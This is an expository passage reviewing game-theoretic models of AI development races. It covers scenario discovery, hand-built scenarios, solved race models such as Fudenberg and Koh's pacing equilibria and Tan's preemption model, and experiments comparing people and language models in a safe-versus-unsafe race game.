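To get a probability, the forecaster has to supply the missing weights. Suppose they give the mixed equilibrium a 60 per cent chance, and 20 per cent each to A going fast alone and B going fast alone. The chance of a joint finish is then 0.6 × 79.5, or about 48 per cent. If they also give a 30 per cent chance that a tie is worth more than 3, in which case a joint finish is certain, the figure rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 47.7, or about 63 per cent. Someone could check this forecast, but most of it comes from the forecaster's opinions about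 behaviour and payoffs. Anyone who disagrees with it should be able to see the weights and change them.

### Finding the conditions behind an outcome

Clustering starts with the paths and groups them by what they share. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes scenario discovery, which starts with an outcome instead. The modeller chooses an outcome of interest, runs the model with many combinations of parameters, and looks for parameter ranges in which that outcome is common. A scenario in this sense is a set of conditions, such as "speeding up costs little and second place is worth little", rather than a story about what the developers do.

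The usual algorithm starts with the full range of every parameter and repeatedly cuts away the thin slice whose removal most increases the share of remaining runs with the chosen outcome. The parameter ranges that are left form a "box". The box's density is the share of runs inside it that have the outcome, and its coverage is the share of all runs with the outcome that fall inside it. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the modeller has to balance the two. The modeller also has to keep the number of conditions small enough for people to remember.

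In the three-step race, the developers finish jointly in every equilibrium when a tie is worth more than fast research costs. If the value of a tie and the cost of fast research are each spread evenly between 0 and 5, this is true of half of the combinations.

| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tie worth more than 2.5, fast research costs less than 2.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Tie worth more than 2, fast research costs less than 3 | 94% | 68% |

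The real rule compares the two parameters, but a box sets a separate limit for each, so neither box expresses the rule. A modeller who suspected this could add the difference between the two as a third parameter, and the algorithm would find the rule immediately. Density and coverage depend on the ranges the modeller chose to test, so they are not probabilities.

If a game has several equilibria, one combination of parameters can lead to different outcomes. For scenario discovery, the modeller then also has to say whether the outcome of interest must occur in every equilibrium or in at least one. Here, when a tie is worth 1 and speed costs 3, a joint finish never happens in four of the equilibria but is more likely than not in the fifth.

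Looking at one parameter at a time would miss this, since a tie worth 2.5 guarantees a joint finish if speed costs 2 but not if it costs 3. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, makes a similar criticism of a paper by Hua and Belfield on how well European competition law would work as AI develops. Hua and Belfield's parameters could combine in 486 ways, so they mostly considered each one separately. But whether it is better for AGI to come in five years or in 20, for example, may depend on how hard it is to make AGI safe.

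### Scenarios built by hand

Most published AI scenarios don't come from a solved game. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, such as who leads AI development and how fast it goes, which can combine in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts to forecast each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. Similarly, a cluster of simulated races can be no more accurate than the payoffs and strategies that produced it.

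*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relies more heavily on judgement. Its five scenarios are a plateau, dominance by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters and kept the nine that seemed most useful and most independent of one another. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead, so there are 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, used its judgement to group the rest, and wrote year-by-year stories. A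 panel of 20 experts then criticised the drafts.

Two of the team's rules for discarding combinations together remove 176 of the 512. The first excludes an escalating US-China race without automated AI research, because the team thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without rapid gains. The second excludes a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. This second rule seems to remove too much. The centre defines a narrow lead as an American developer being less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, which is also true if the American developer is behind. The rule therefore excludes a world in which a Chinese developer is the clear front-runner, even though that world is consistent.

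The team selected scenarios for relevance as well as plausibility. It left out a scenario in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did not consider this unlikely, but it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The number of the ten endings that involve misuse is therefore not evidence of how likely misuse is. The centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously.

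Outside experts also changed the stories. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers argued that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the team kept both endings. A game theorist might model these as two equilibria of the same race. The team also gave the same opening to scenarios that develop alike until a distinctive event, much as paths in a game tree share their early branches.

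People can also produce trajectories by taking the developers' roles in a game, as in Avin and colleagues' role-play. Gruetzemacher (2024) reports recurring themes from such games, including fragile international agreements and unexpected crises.

Writers of scenarios can include events that a modeller hasn't put into the state. One of the centre's endings involves an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of computing power. The three-step race could never produce such an invasion. But scenario writers don't have to show that anyone would want to do what the story requires. For example, the centre's list of parameters includes whether there is a binding agreement between at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. In a game-tree model, the agreement would last only if, in every state the race could reach, each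 party expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

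## What do published models of AI races find when they are solved?

Several researchers have modeled whether self-interested AI developers would hold back without being forced to, and their results seem to conflict. In some models, developers race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and in others they slow down without a treaty. Much of the conflict comes from a few assumptions, above all about what happens to a developer that waits.

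### One choice between speed and safety

These models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote in 2013. In its model, each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and a less safe winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which Roussel and colleagues call an information hazard.

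In a version with two teams, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. For each team, losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. At that level, a little more safety would reduce a team's chance of winning just enough to cancel the benefit of a safer win.

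If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, the highest level at which the weaker team can't beat it even with no safety at all. A lead of 0.8 means a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a partly different result. When capabilities become public, states far apart in capability compete less, while closely matched states cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky overall than private information, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's race is as decisive as possible, because the highest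 score always wins. In the two-team version, the two effects of public information cancel out. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, and the average chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. It finds that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A policy that gives every developer more computing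 power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another.

In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, which also has a single decision, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This threshold assumes a winner-takes-all race, and under their formula it falls to 0.8 if a safe loss is worth 30 per cent of a safe win. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state that races is then less sure of winning.

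In another case, one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both behave alike. The leader pauses and the laggard races if catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. In a real race, the laggard might later catch up, and both states would have to decide again, which could lead to a joint pause or a sprint. A model without time can't represent the difference between these outcomes, because its players can't see a rival slow down, respond to it, or stop for a year and start again.

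### Build now or wait to understand

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states with no fixed last period. Each state's position in the race is its level of technical knowledge, which grows partly by luck, so the laggard can catch up or overtake. In each period, a state can wait or build the technology. If it builds, it chooses between the most capable version it knows how to make and a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version improves the state's chances of winning but also makes a disaster for both sides more likely.

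In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the race can become more or less dangerous when the laggard catches up, depending on how hostile the states are and how far apart they were. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the race is more dangerous when the two are level. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners to try to win. The danger then falls if it draws level, because it has a good chance of winning without cutting corners. Rivals that are far behind tend to give up.

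Safety research can also backfire in this race. Suppose the state values winning at 10 and a disaster at −30. A cautious version of the technology wins half the time and causes a disaster 2 per cent of the time, so it is worth 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. A powerful version wins 80 per cent of the time but causes a disaster 20 per cent of the time, so it is worth 8 − 6 = 2. The state therefore chooses the cautious version.

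Then researchers halve the powerful version's risk. It is now worth 8 − 3 = 5, so the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The research makes disaster less likely only if it brings the powerful version's risk below 2 per cent. If the rivals were bitter enemies, for whom winning might be worth 30, the state would have used the powerful version from the start, and any improvement in its safety would have helped. In their model, Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when hostility is high, although hostility itself never makes the race safer.

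*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. No outside party enforces the deal, so each side has to gain by keeping it.

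When the rewards for technological leadership are high, the pact in *The IAEA Solution* can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A likely reason is that a close rival would want too much in return for giving up its chance of winning, while the leader would gain little from a deal with a distant one. If the prize is 10 and the leader's other discoveries are worth 2 to the laggard, a laggard with a 40 per cent chance of winning would refuse. One with a 2 per cent chance would accept, but the leader might prefer to keep its discoveries.

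### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study whether two companies would voluntarily hold back for as long as safety research needs. Each company can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and the state of the game consists of both companies' capabilities and a safety threshold. The threshold represents progress in alignment research or institutions, and it advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1.

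While the more capable company is above the threshold, there is a hazard, or chance per year of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. It stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows. Research has no direct cost. If a company has capability A and its rival has capability B, the company earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β. A company therefore gains from its own research and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

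Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, so a company's research at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same everywhere above it. Both companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and both start exactly on the threshold.

If both race, their profits grow at 10 per cent a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow at 5 per cent and there is no risk. Both therefore do better by racing together than by keeping pace together if the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. This lower cutoff equals (1 − g)(α − β).

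The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, or 10 per cent, applies to a company whose rival will race whatever happens. If that company is ahead, slowing to the threshold's speed lowers its profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it gains by slowing only if the hazard it avoids exceeds 10 per cent.

| Hazard above the threshold | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
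| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every state is not |

No promise to pace can hold below the lower cutoff. A company that races forever from the threshold is never behind its rival, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever the rival does. If the payoff when both race is higher than the payoff from pacing, one of the companies will start racing.

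At a hazard of 8 per cent, pacing is worth 10 times a company's current annual profit and racing 7.7 times. Both companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. The chance of disaster within ten years is 55 per cent in the racing equilibrium and zero in the pacing one. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the companies reach.

More dangerous technology can therefore be safer in equilibrium. At a hazard of 4 per cent, the companies can't sustain pacing, and if they race, they face a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. At 12 per cent, they can keep to the threshold and avoid the risk altogether.

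### When a leader waits for its rival

In the pacing equilibrium, if one company is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader decides how far above the threshold to go before it stops and waits, either for safety or for its rival. With a constant hazard, the leader either starts waiting immediately or races forever.

If the hazard is again 8 per cent and the leader is on the threshold with a lead worth two years of research at full speed, the follower needs four years to catch up once the leader slows to the threshold's speed. The leader makes less profit during those years, but afterwards both companies can keep pace safely. Waiting is worth 8.5 times the leader's current annual profit, compared with 7.7 times for racing forever, so the leader waits. With a lead of five years, the follower would need ten years to catch up and waiting would be worth only 7.4 times, so the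 leader races forever. The leader switches from waiting to racing at a lead of about 3.9 years.

Companies can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and the risk continues during the pause. With these numbers, they pause if they are up to 1.1 years of full-speed research above the threshold, but race forever if they are further above it, even in the pacing equilibrium.

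The same equilibrium can therefore produce either a safe trajectory or a disastrous one, depending only on where the race starts. Besides knowing which equilibrium the companies are playing, forecasters also need to know the size of the lead and the distance to the threshold.

If the hazard starts small and grows with distance, the leader may do something in between. In one example that Fudenberg and Koh solve, the leader races a little further above the threshold, then pauses while its rival catches up. Both then wait for safety before moving on together. An observer who saw only the first step might conclude that the leader had decided to race.

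### What moves the boundary

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2.5 and 5 per cent, and a hazard of 8 per cent rules out racing in every state. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing companies get less far ahead of safety. But it reduces what they gain by racing too, and under the assumptions of Fudenberg and Koh the second effect is at least as strong.

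Very fast safety progress doesn't always end the race. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium for a range of hazards when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. This is because companies that advance only slightly faster than safety stay close to the threshold for a long time, where the hazard is tiny.

Patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger then comes later in the race and patient companies give it more weight. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff.

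Letting companies punish past conduct with the first section's grim trigger makes their bargain easier to describe, but it doesn't allow pacing at any lower hazard. Under the grim trigger, both companies race forever once either breaks away. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower cutoff is the same as before.

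Fudenberg and Koh show that below the lower cutoff every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to racing, but their proof requires companies to discount the future heavily. With the numbers above, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 50 per cent a year. More patient companies might reach a different outcome.

Cooperation between rivals need not be safe in this model. When both racing and pacing are equilibria and α is larger than the sum of the discount rate and the constant hazard, the companies can both earn more by taking turns to develop than by pacing. Each accepts the danger of the other's turn in return for its own. Cooperation therefore serves the companies' joint profits, and it improves safety only when the safer course is also the more profitable one.

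Secrecy makes pacing harder. In the version with a deployment lag, hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor risk until the company deploys them. A company that races secretly gains a half-year lead for every year it goes unnoticed, and keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. Joint pacing survives lags of up to about eight years at a hazard of 8 per cent, but only about two years at 6 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their internal work.

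The assumption that most favors waiting is that profit grows smoothly with capability and the race has no finishing line. A leader that waits loses some profit for a few years, then shares a growing market. If the next step gave its owner permanent control of that market, waiting for a rival to catch up would be much less attractive. The model also assumes that companies know exactly where the threshold is, which real developers do not.

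### If stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) changes two of these assumptions. Each company advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Only further development creates risk, so once both companies have stopped, they keep their profits without any more danger. In effect, disaster strikes when the more advanced company crosses a limit that nobody can see in advance.

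Suppose that research raises a company's own profit at a rate of 4 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 2 per cent a year. The annual chance of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points each year. The companies would do best to stop together after ten years, when this annual chance reaches 2 per cent and equals the net growth rate of their profits. The total chance of disaster by then is about 10 per cent.

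But if one company stopped after ten years, the other could still raise its profit by 4 per cent a year by going on alone, so it would continue until year 20. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, at least one company reaches year 20, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. Neither goes further as long as each can see immediately when the other stops, because a company that stops in year 20 knows that its rival will stop too.

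In more general cases, the equilibrium race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a company would take it if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection usually helps. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival is a type that will never stop. In this version, every equilibrium leads to disaster when trust is low. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped a better option than stopping first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

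### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) reaches the bleakest result. Two players each choose when to deploy AGI. Its market value changes at random, and the chance that it is aligned rises with time spent on safety research. Although the race takes place over time, the result comes from a single comparison between the payoffs of leading and following at the moment of deployment.

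The third section gave the payoff from deploying first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, where V is the market's value, S the follower's share, π the chance of alignment, D the cost of catastrophe and I the investment. The follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions and cancels out when a player compares them, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between leading and following.

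Suppose that V is 100, D is 500, I is 20, π is 0.8 and the follower gets no share. Deploying first is worth −40 and following is worth −100, so a player that sees only these two options deploys and expects a loss. If only the market value V changes, the player prefers leading to following when V is above 25, but deployment is profitable only when V is above 150. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 275 and leaves the lower end at 25.

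A player that thinks it is safer than its rival is even more willing to deploy. If it believes that its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 25. This is more than the investment of 20, so the player would rather deploy an AGI with no market value than let its rival go first. A larger loss from catastrophe, D, would then make it more willing to deploy.

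The comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys, in which neither wins the market or suffers a catastrophe. Suppose that this outcome is worth 0 to each player, and that if both deploy, each has an even chance of taking the market, with the same chance of catastrophe as before.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| Player 1 deploys | −40, −100 | −80, −80 |

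This is a stag hunt, so each player should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects its rival to wait. A larger catastrophe makes deploying less attractive when the rival waits, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon also found in their race between two countries. Waiting also gives both players time to make AGI safer, perhaps safe enough that deploying it becomes profitable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes its difference from Abraham and colleagues to its assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. The result follows from that assumption, but it only shows what a player should do when its rival is about to deploy, not that both players must reach that point.

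The model's result on the size of the prize is clearer. With the original numbers, the range in which players deploy at an expected loss disappears if the follower gets about 45 per cent of the market. Tan therefore proposes agreements to share the winnings, along with making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

### Races without a shared disaster

Root starts with a single game between the United States and China, with no risk of shared catastrophe. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems.

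Repeated play lets the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, but that threat works only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. A weapon that could permanently disable a rival would remove the threat and make an early attack more tempting, so repeated play can make things worse.

*The Power Game*, an unsigned and unreviewed draft, does not include a disaster. Its two laboratories choose how much to train in each period, and only the gap between them matters. The draft's main question is why laboratories would keep racing after ordinary users have stopped noticing improvements.

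Small gains in reliability matter much more in long tasks than in short ones. An AI system that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time finishes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9 per cent brings this to 99 per cent, a difference a household may hardly notice. But the chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Businesses can move on to longer and more valuable tasks as reliability improves, so the laboratories still have something to compete for.

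Two equally capable laboratories therefore never both stop training in the one-period game, as long as they can choose small enough amounts. If both stopped, either could take the lead at almost no cost by training a little. The fixed supply of computing power limits how much the race can consume, but the race can still become extremely expensive. At the prices worked out in the third section, training with half the capacity costs 100, while training with 90 per cent costs 900. *The Power Game* concludes that much of the money spent on an escalating race would go to the owners of computing power.

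The game includes no safety risks, so its laboratories have no safety reason to slow down. The draft is therefore no evidence that real laboratories would refuse to slow down if they feared a disaster. It also doesn't predict how much real laboratories would train, because its numbers don't come from data on them.

### Which question each model answers

The models reach different results about information because their players learn different things at different times. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making their only choice, so a team that learns its rival is close cuts safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies learn whether their rival is keeping to its pace and can change their own speed in response. Inspections might therefore make matters worse if they revealed a laboratory's test scores just before a launch, but could help if they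 confirmed that it had not secretly sped up.

The models also differ on whether fear of disaster makes developers more careful. A developer is more careful when it can reduce the danger by holding back, either because its rival will hold back too or because the developer is ahead and its own research creates the danger. If the rival will go ahead anyway and cause the same disaster, fear doesn't make the developer more careful.

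| Model | Question | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | How much safety does a team give up in a single choice? | The highest score always wins | Racing, and more information can make it worse |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Does knowing a rival's capability make a single choice safer? | How much a small lead improves the chance of winning | Public information is safer than private, unless small leads are highly decisive |
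| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How do companies divide limited resources? | More companies share a fixed pool | More racing and less safety |
| Roussel and colleagues | Is a mutual pause stable if states choose once? | How bad catastrophe is compared with the value of a safe win | Racing at low cost, pausing at high cost, either in between |
| Stafford and colleagues | When does a state build before it understands the risks? | Hostility, and how close the laggard is | A laggard waits if hostility is moderate and cuts corners if it is high and the race is close |
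| Stafford and Trager | Can a leader persuade a laggard to stay out? | The leader has other discoveries to share | Cooperation, but only at a medium gap if the rewards of leading are high |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Will companies slow to the pace of safety? | Profit grows smoothly, and companies can change speed | Racing at low hazard, pacing at high hazard, either in between |
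| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | How far do companies go before stopping for good? | Each can see the other stop | Both stop, but possibly later than would be best for them |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Should a player deploy if its rival is about to? | Waiting doesn't prevent the disaster | Racing, however large the disaster |
| Root | How do new weapons and risks change rivalry between two countries? | Whether shared risks accumulate | Sabotage without them, and possible cooperation with them |
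| *The Power Game* (unreviewed draft) | Why keep training when consumers are satisfied? | Businesses value longer tasks, and there is no disaster | Racing, with high prices for computing power |

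## Do people, language models and fixed-rule simulations follow the same paths?

The solved models in the previous section assume that developers choose what is best for themselves and expect their rivals to do the same. Other researchers have replaced these developers with people, language models or fixed rules. The resulting races are often quite different from equilibrium play and from one another.

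### What equilibrium predicts in a race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the race introduced in the first section. In each round, choosing Unsafe moves a player half a step further than choosing Safe and earns them 1.4 more. When the race ends, the player who is ahead wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

Only a player that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. A player that finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds. The probability of a setback is a fixed cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. The experimenters used caps of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. With the 60 per cent cap, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

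The fifth section gives equilibria for players who choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The experimenters also solved the game with two more strategies, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe, that then copy the rival's previous choice. With all four strategies available, equilibrium players choose Unsafe in every round at caps of 10 and 60 per cent, and Safe in every round at 90 per cent.

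Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium here, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step, and then choose Safe until the end. In a nine-round race with a cap of 90 per cent, that single choice carries a 10 per cent risk. The rival's expected payoff is (100 + 2.4 + 8) × 0.9, or about 99, compared with 59 if it had also stayed Safe. A player that copies its rival is much harder to exploit because it can respond to the first Unsafe choice.

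A player can also use copying to lose on purpose. At a cap of 90 per cent, two players that always choose Unsafe average 6.8 each. If one of them instead starts with Safe and then copies, it stays half a step behind for the whole race. It gives up the prize but earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 on average, without any risk. At a cap of 60 per cent, two players that always choose Unsafe average 27.2 each, so losing on purpose is no longer the better choice.

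### What people did

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against another participant and could see both players' past choices, earnings, progress and risk. The prize was worth £2.

From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at a cap of 10 per cent and 56 per cent of the time at both higher caps. In equilibrium, they would always choose Unsafe at the middle cap and never at the highest.

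The experimenters registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected more Safe choices at a cap of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they would choose Unsafe in the race.

The experimenters added the 10 per cent treatment later, after revising their model, and people did choose Unsafe more often in it. This is only weak support for the revised model, because the mix of participants also changed. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the new group, but only 24 of the 105 in the 60 per cent group. Once the experimenters controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were no longer statistically significant.

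The finding in the paper's title is exploratory, because the experimenters looked for the pattern after their registered predictions had failed. In their most detailed statistical model, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out each person's first choice. In their simpler models, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

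One possible reason for this reversal is that Unsafe choices create leads, so people inclined to choose Unsafe tend to be ahead. Comparing leaders with followers then partly compares bold people with cautious ones. This could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind.

Even if players do tend to take more risks when behind, fear need not be the reason. A player that is going to lose faces no setback, so each further Unsafe choice earns it an extra 1.4 at no added risk, while a leader adds to its own risk with every such choice. A calculating player might therefore also take more risks when behind. This reason for taking risks would be weaker if an accident at a lagging AI developer would harm the developer itself or everyone else.

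The rival's last choice was a better predictor. In the simpler models, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so. But when the experimenters allowed each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable model without that adjustment, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect that some pairs were more aggressive than others overall.

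### When strategies spread by imitation

The Anh Han, one of the two experimenters, has also studied AI races with evolutionary game theory. In these models, no player works out a best response. Each member of a population has a strategy, earns its average payoff against the others, and sometimes copies another member that is doing better. In the model that accompanies the experiment, a player with strategy B copies one with strategy A with probability

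1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the two strategies' average payoffs, and β measures how strongly players respond to the difference. If β is 2, a player copies a strategy that earns 1 more about 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0.01, it copies a strategy that earns 40 more only about 60 per cent of the time. Players also occasionally switch to a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

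The model predicts how common each strategy will be in the long run. With 100 players and β at 2, most players always choose Unsafe when the cap is below about 20 per cent. Between 20 and 60 per cent, the most common strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy. Above 60 per cent, the most common strategy is to start with Safe and then copy.

At the three caps in the experiment, this is almost the same as the equilibrium prediction. But when a game has several equilibria, imitation can also select one of them. At a cap of 70 per cent, two players that always choose Unsafe earn 20.4 each, while two that start with Safe and then copy each other earn 59 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no player in either pair can gain by switching alone.

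Players who imitate one another's strategies will probably leave the Unsafe equilibrium. A player who always chooses Unsafe and one who starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent earn the same against each other, so the second strategy can replace the first by chance. Once most players use the second strategy, someone who starts with Safe earns about 25 against them, while they earn about 20 against one another. Others then imitate the Safe start. An equilibrium that holds against any single deviation can therefore still break down after a series of changes that lower nobody's payoff.

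To match what people did, however, the experimenters had to set β at about 0.01 and let players switch at random 5 per cent of the time. With these settings, players respond only weakly to payoffs. The match does not test the model, because the experimenters chose the settings to fit the data.

Each participant played only once, so strategies could not have spread by imitation during the experiment. Any imitation would have had to happen earlier, in people's experience of other games. Imitation seems even less suited to a race between a few AI developers, who have few past races to copy from and may not survive a bad choice.

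### Language models in the developers' place

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports what seven language models did in the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares five of them with people and with the imitation model at β = 2. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
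| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose Unsafe in 33 and 22 per cent of the first five rounds, respectively. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate suggests it also chose Safe at the 60 per cent cap, where the equilibrium with four strategies is Unsafe.

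GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average at every cap, but similar averages can come from very different paths. The researchers used a clustering program to group trajectories by the players' choices and positions in the first five rounds. It found 11 groups and left about 13 per cent of trajectories ungrouped. Human trajectories appeared in all 11 groups, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Over half of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories fitted none of the groups.

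Scenarios can be generated by having language models play the developers. With GPT-5-nano in every role, the simulated races would be mostly safe and very similar, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite they would be mostly unsafe. Clustering either set of races could produce a few distinct scenarios, but these would largely reflect the choice of model. Using several models would add variety, though the modeller would still decide how often each one appears.

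The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The researchers told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A modeller who describes one chief executive as cautious and another as bold therefore decides much of the result in advance. By contrast, people who made the safest choices in the gambling task behaved much like those who made the riskiest choices when both groups played the race.

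In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading if it was given no description of the executive. This is consistent with the title of the human experiment. When the executive was described as bold, the pattern reversed, with GPT-5-nano choosing Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. The researchers suspect the reversal occurred because Unsafe choices put players in the lead, which may also have happened among people.

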